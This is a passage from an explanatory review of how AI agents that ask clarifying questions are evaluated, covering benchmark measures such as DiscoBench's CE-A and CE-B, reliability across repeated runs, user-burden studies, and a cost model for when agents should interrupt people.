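Thirteen models is also a small sample for estimating a correlation. The 95% interval for question precision runs from 0.56 to 0.97, so the link is probably real but could explain from 31% to 94% of the variance. The interval for the number of rounds runs from −0.84 to 0.58, so the link could be strongly negative or moderately positive, and the data don't show that length is irrelevant. Most models also averaged a similar number of rounds, which left little variation for detecting a correlation.

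Across 1,421 individual dialogues, the correlation between precision and passing was 0.53, or 28% of the variance. This is a better guide to how much the questions matter in a single case, but it still mixes strong and weak models. A strong model may both ask good questions and give good advice, without one causing the other. Comparing dialogues by the same model and scoring only the final advice would be more informative.

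Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, measure question quality without including it in the success rate. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 web search tasks with 463 ambiguities. Each task is a chain of steps, and the simulated user provides a clue when the agent asks about the right thing. The paper defines two measures over the steps at which the agent asked something:

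- CE-A is the share in which the question addressed the ambiguity.
- CE-B is the share in which the question addressed the ambiguity and the agent then completed the step.

| Model | Questions per task | CE-A | CE-B | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.84 | 93.8% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 92.0% | 88.3% | 39.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 60.7% | 16.1% |
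| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.07 | 94.7% | 89.5% | 12.3% |

The gap between the two measures shows how often a model asked the right question and still failed the step. It is 18 points for MiniMax-M2.7 and less than 5 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro.

Qwen3.6-Max leads on both measures but has the lowest success rate of the 11 models tested. It asked only about 15 questions in the whole test, and neither measure counts the ambiguities it ignored. Both measures should be reported alongside how many of the ambiguities the agent asked about.

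Models succeeded much more often when they asked. At 146 ambiguous steps that nine models all reached, the models completed 93.4% of the steps when they searched and then asked. They completed 56.5% when they guessed after at most three searches, and 51.9% when they guessed after more than three. These figures probably overstate the benefit of asking, since models may ask more often when they already understand what is missing.

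Tao and colleagues also ran the test with a prompt that warned the models about possible ambiguity. The average success rate across ten models rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 nearly doubled its questions, from 0.58 to 1.05 per task, but its success rate fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

### Solving the same case again

A success rate from one run also doesn't show how reliably an agent solves each case. *Claw-Eval* runs every consultation three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92.1% of the consultations at least once but only 65.8% all three times. For MiMo V2 Omni, the figures were 63.2% and 15.8%. The higher figure for each model doesn't apply to someone who uses an agent only once per problem.

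Wang and Mahjoubfar also test reliability by taking dialogues that ended in a supported right answer, reversing one randomly chosen yes/no reply, and letting the model continue from there. Averaged over the five gallery types, Gemma4-31B still found the dress 59.1% of the time and Step3-VL-10B 29.9%. Since people sometimes answer wrongly, this test is a useful addition to a success rate measured with an accurate simulated user.

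### What a turn costs the person

Simulated users never get tired or lose interest, so only tests with real people can show how many questions people will answer. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), 21 crowd workers answered questions that a system asked to identify a particular item. They answered 15 questions per item on average, with a median of 12, and 71.4% said they were willing to answer 10 to 20. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) recruited 53 people in the United States for a similar task. They answered 11.4 questions per product on average, and half said they were willing to answer 6 to 10.

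These numbers are probably too high for everyday use. The participants had signed up for paid work, and the questions were quick. In the first study, the median answer took five seconds, so 12 questions would take about a minute. Looking up a software version or finding an old receipt to answer one question can take longer than answering all 12, but it still counts as one turn.

The number of questions people answer is also a poor measure of patience, because they may stop when they are satisfied. In the study of picture-making assistants, people answered fewer questions with the better assistant. To find out when people give up, a test has to record why they stopped.

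Two dialogues with the same number of questions can also differ in how tiring they are. To isolate this difference, Zhang and colleagues designed a comparison in which raters read two conversations about the same task and choose the more tiring one, without knowing which method produced which. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations contain the same number of questions, but one has a higher burden under the paper's cost formula. The raters also judge the burden of the questions directly, but their instructions for that judgement include the formula's ingredients, so agreement between those judgements and the formula would be weaker evidence for it. The raters also only read the conversations, which is less tiring than being interrupted by them.

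Satisfaction ratings can miss a more serious problem. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. The researchers planted errors in some of the recommendations by breaking a condition the person had stated. When the assistant asked questions, people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the questions had covered.

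Clarifying questions could raise user satisfaction while making users more likely to miss errors. This possibility is a problem for any score that uses satisfaction to set the value of questions, as PARADISE does. A test with real users can measure the effect by planting errors in some answers and counting how many people accept them.

A turn count also leaves out when a question arrives and what the agent does while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study people who oversee several agents at once. Their mathematical model assigns separate penalties to interrupting the person, the time the person spends answering, each period of delay and each search the agent makes on its own.

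In one of their examples, an agent has one period of other work to do and a 50% chance of finding the missing fact with a single search. The person is available in half of all periods. An interruption, an answer and a period of delay each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent can search first and ask only if that fails, or it can ask at once, search if the person is busy, and withdraw the question if it finds the fact. The table gives the expected values.

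| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Questions answered | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Searches | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Periods until finished | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Total cost | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Asking right away means more questions for the person but a slightly lower total cost than searching first, because the agent can do its other work while the person answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask. But the result depends heavily on the assumed costs. If the cost of an interruption were set above 1.1 instead of at 1, searching first would have the lower total cost.

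When several agents share one person, each question can also delay the other agents. Suppose two agents can do nothing more until the person answers them, and the person is available half the time and answers one question per period. The agent whose question comes second waits two periods longer on average than it would if it had the person to itself, but both dialogues are still one turn long.

### Which figure to add

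The most useful extra figure depends on what the test is for.

| Purpose | Figure to report |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to trust the agent's right answers | Share of all cases that end with a right answer supported by the dialogue |
| Finding out what to improve | Success rate of a second model on the same dialogues, with direct guesses removed |
| Comparing how well agents ask | Share of ambiguities the agent asked about, and share of its questions that led to progress |
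| Relying on an agent without supervision | Share of cases it solves on every one of several attempts |
| Offering an agent to the public | Time people spend answering, why they stop, and how many planted errors they accept |
| Having one person oversee several agents | Number of interruptions, and how long tasks wait for an answer |

The first three need only saved dialogues and, for some checks, a list of the facts or ambiguities in each case, so researchers can often add them after a test. The fourth needs repeated runs, and the last two need real people.
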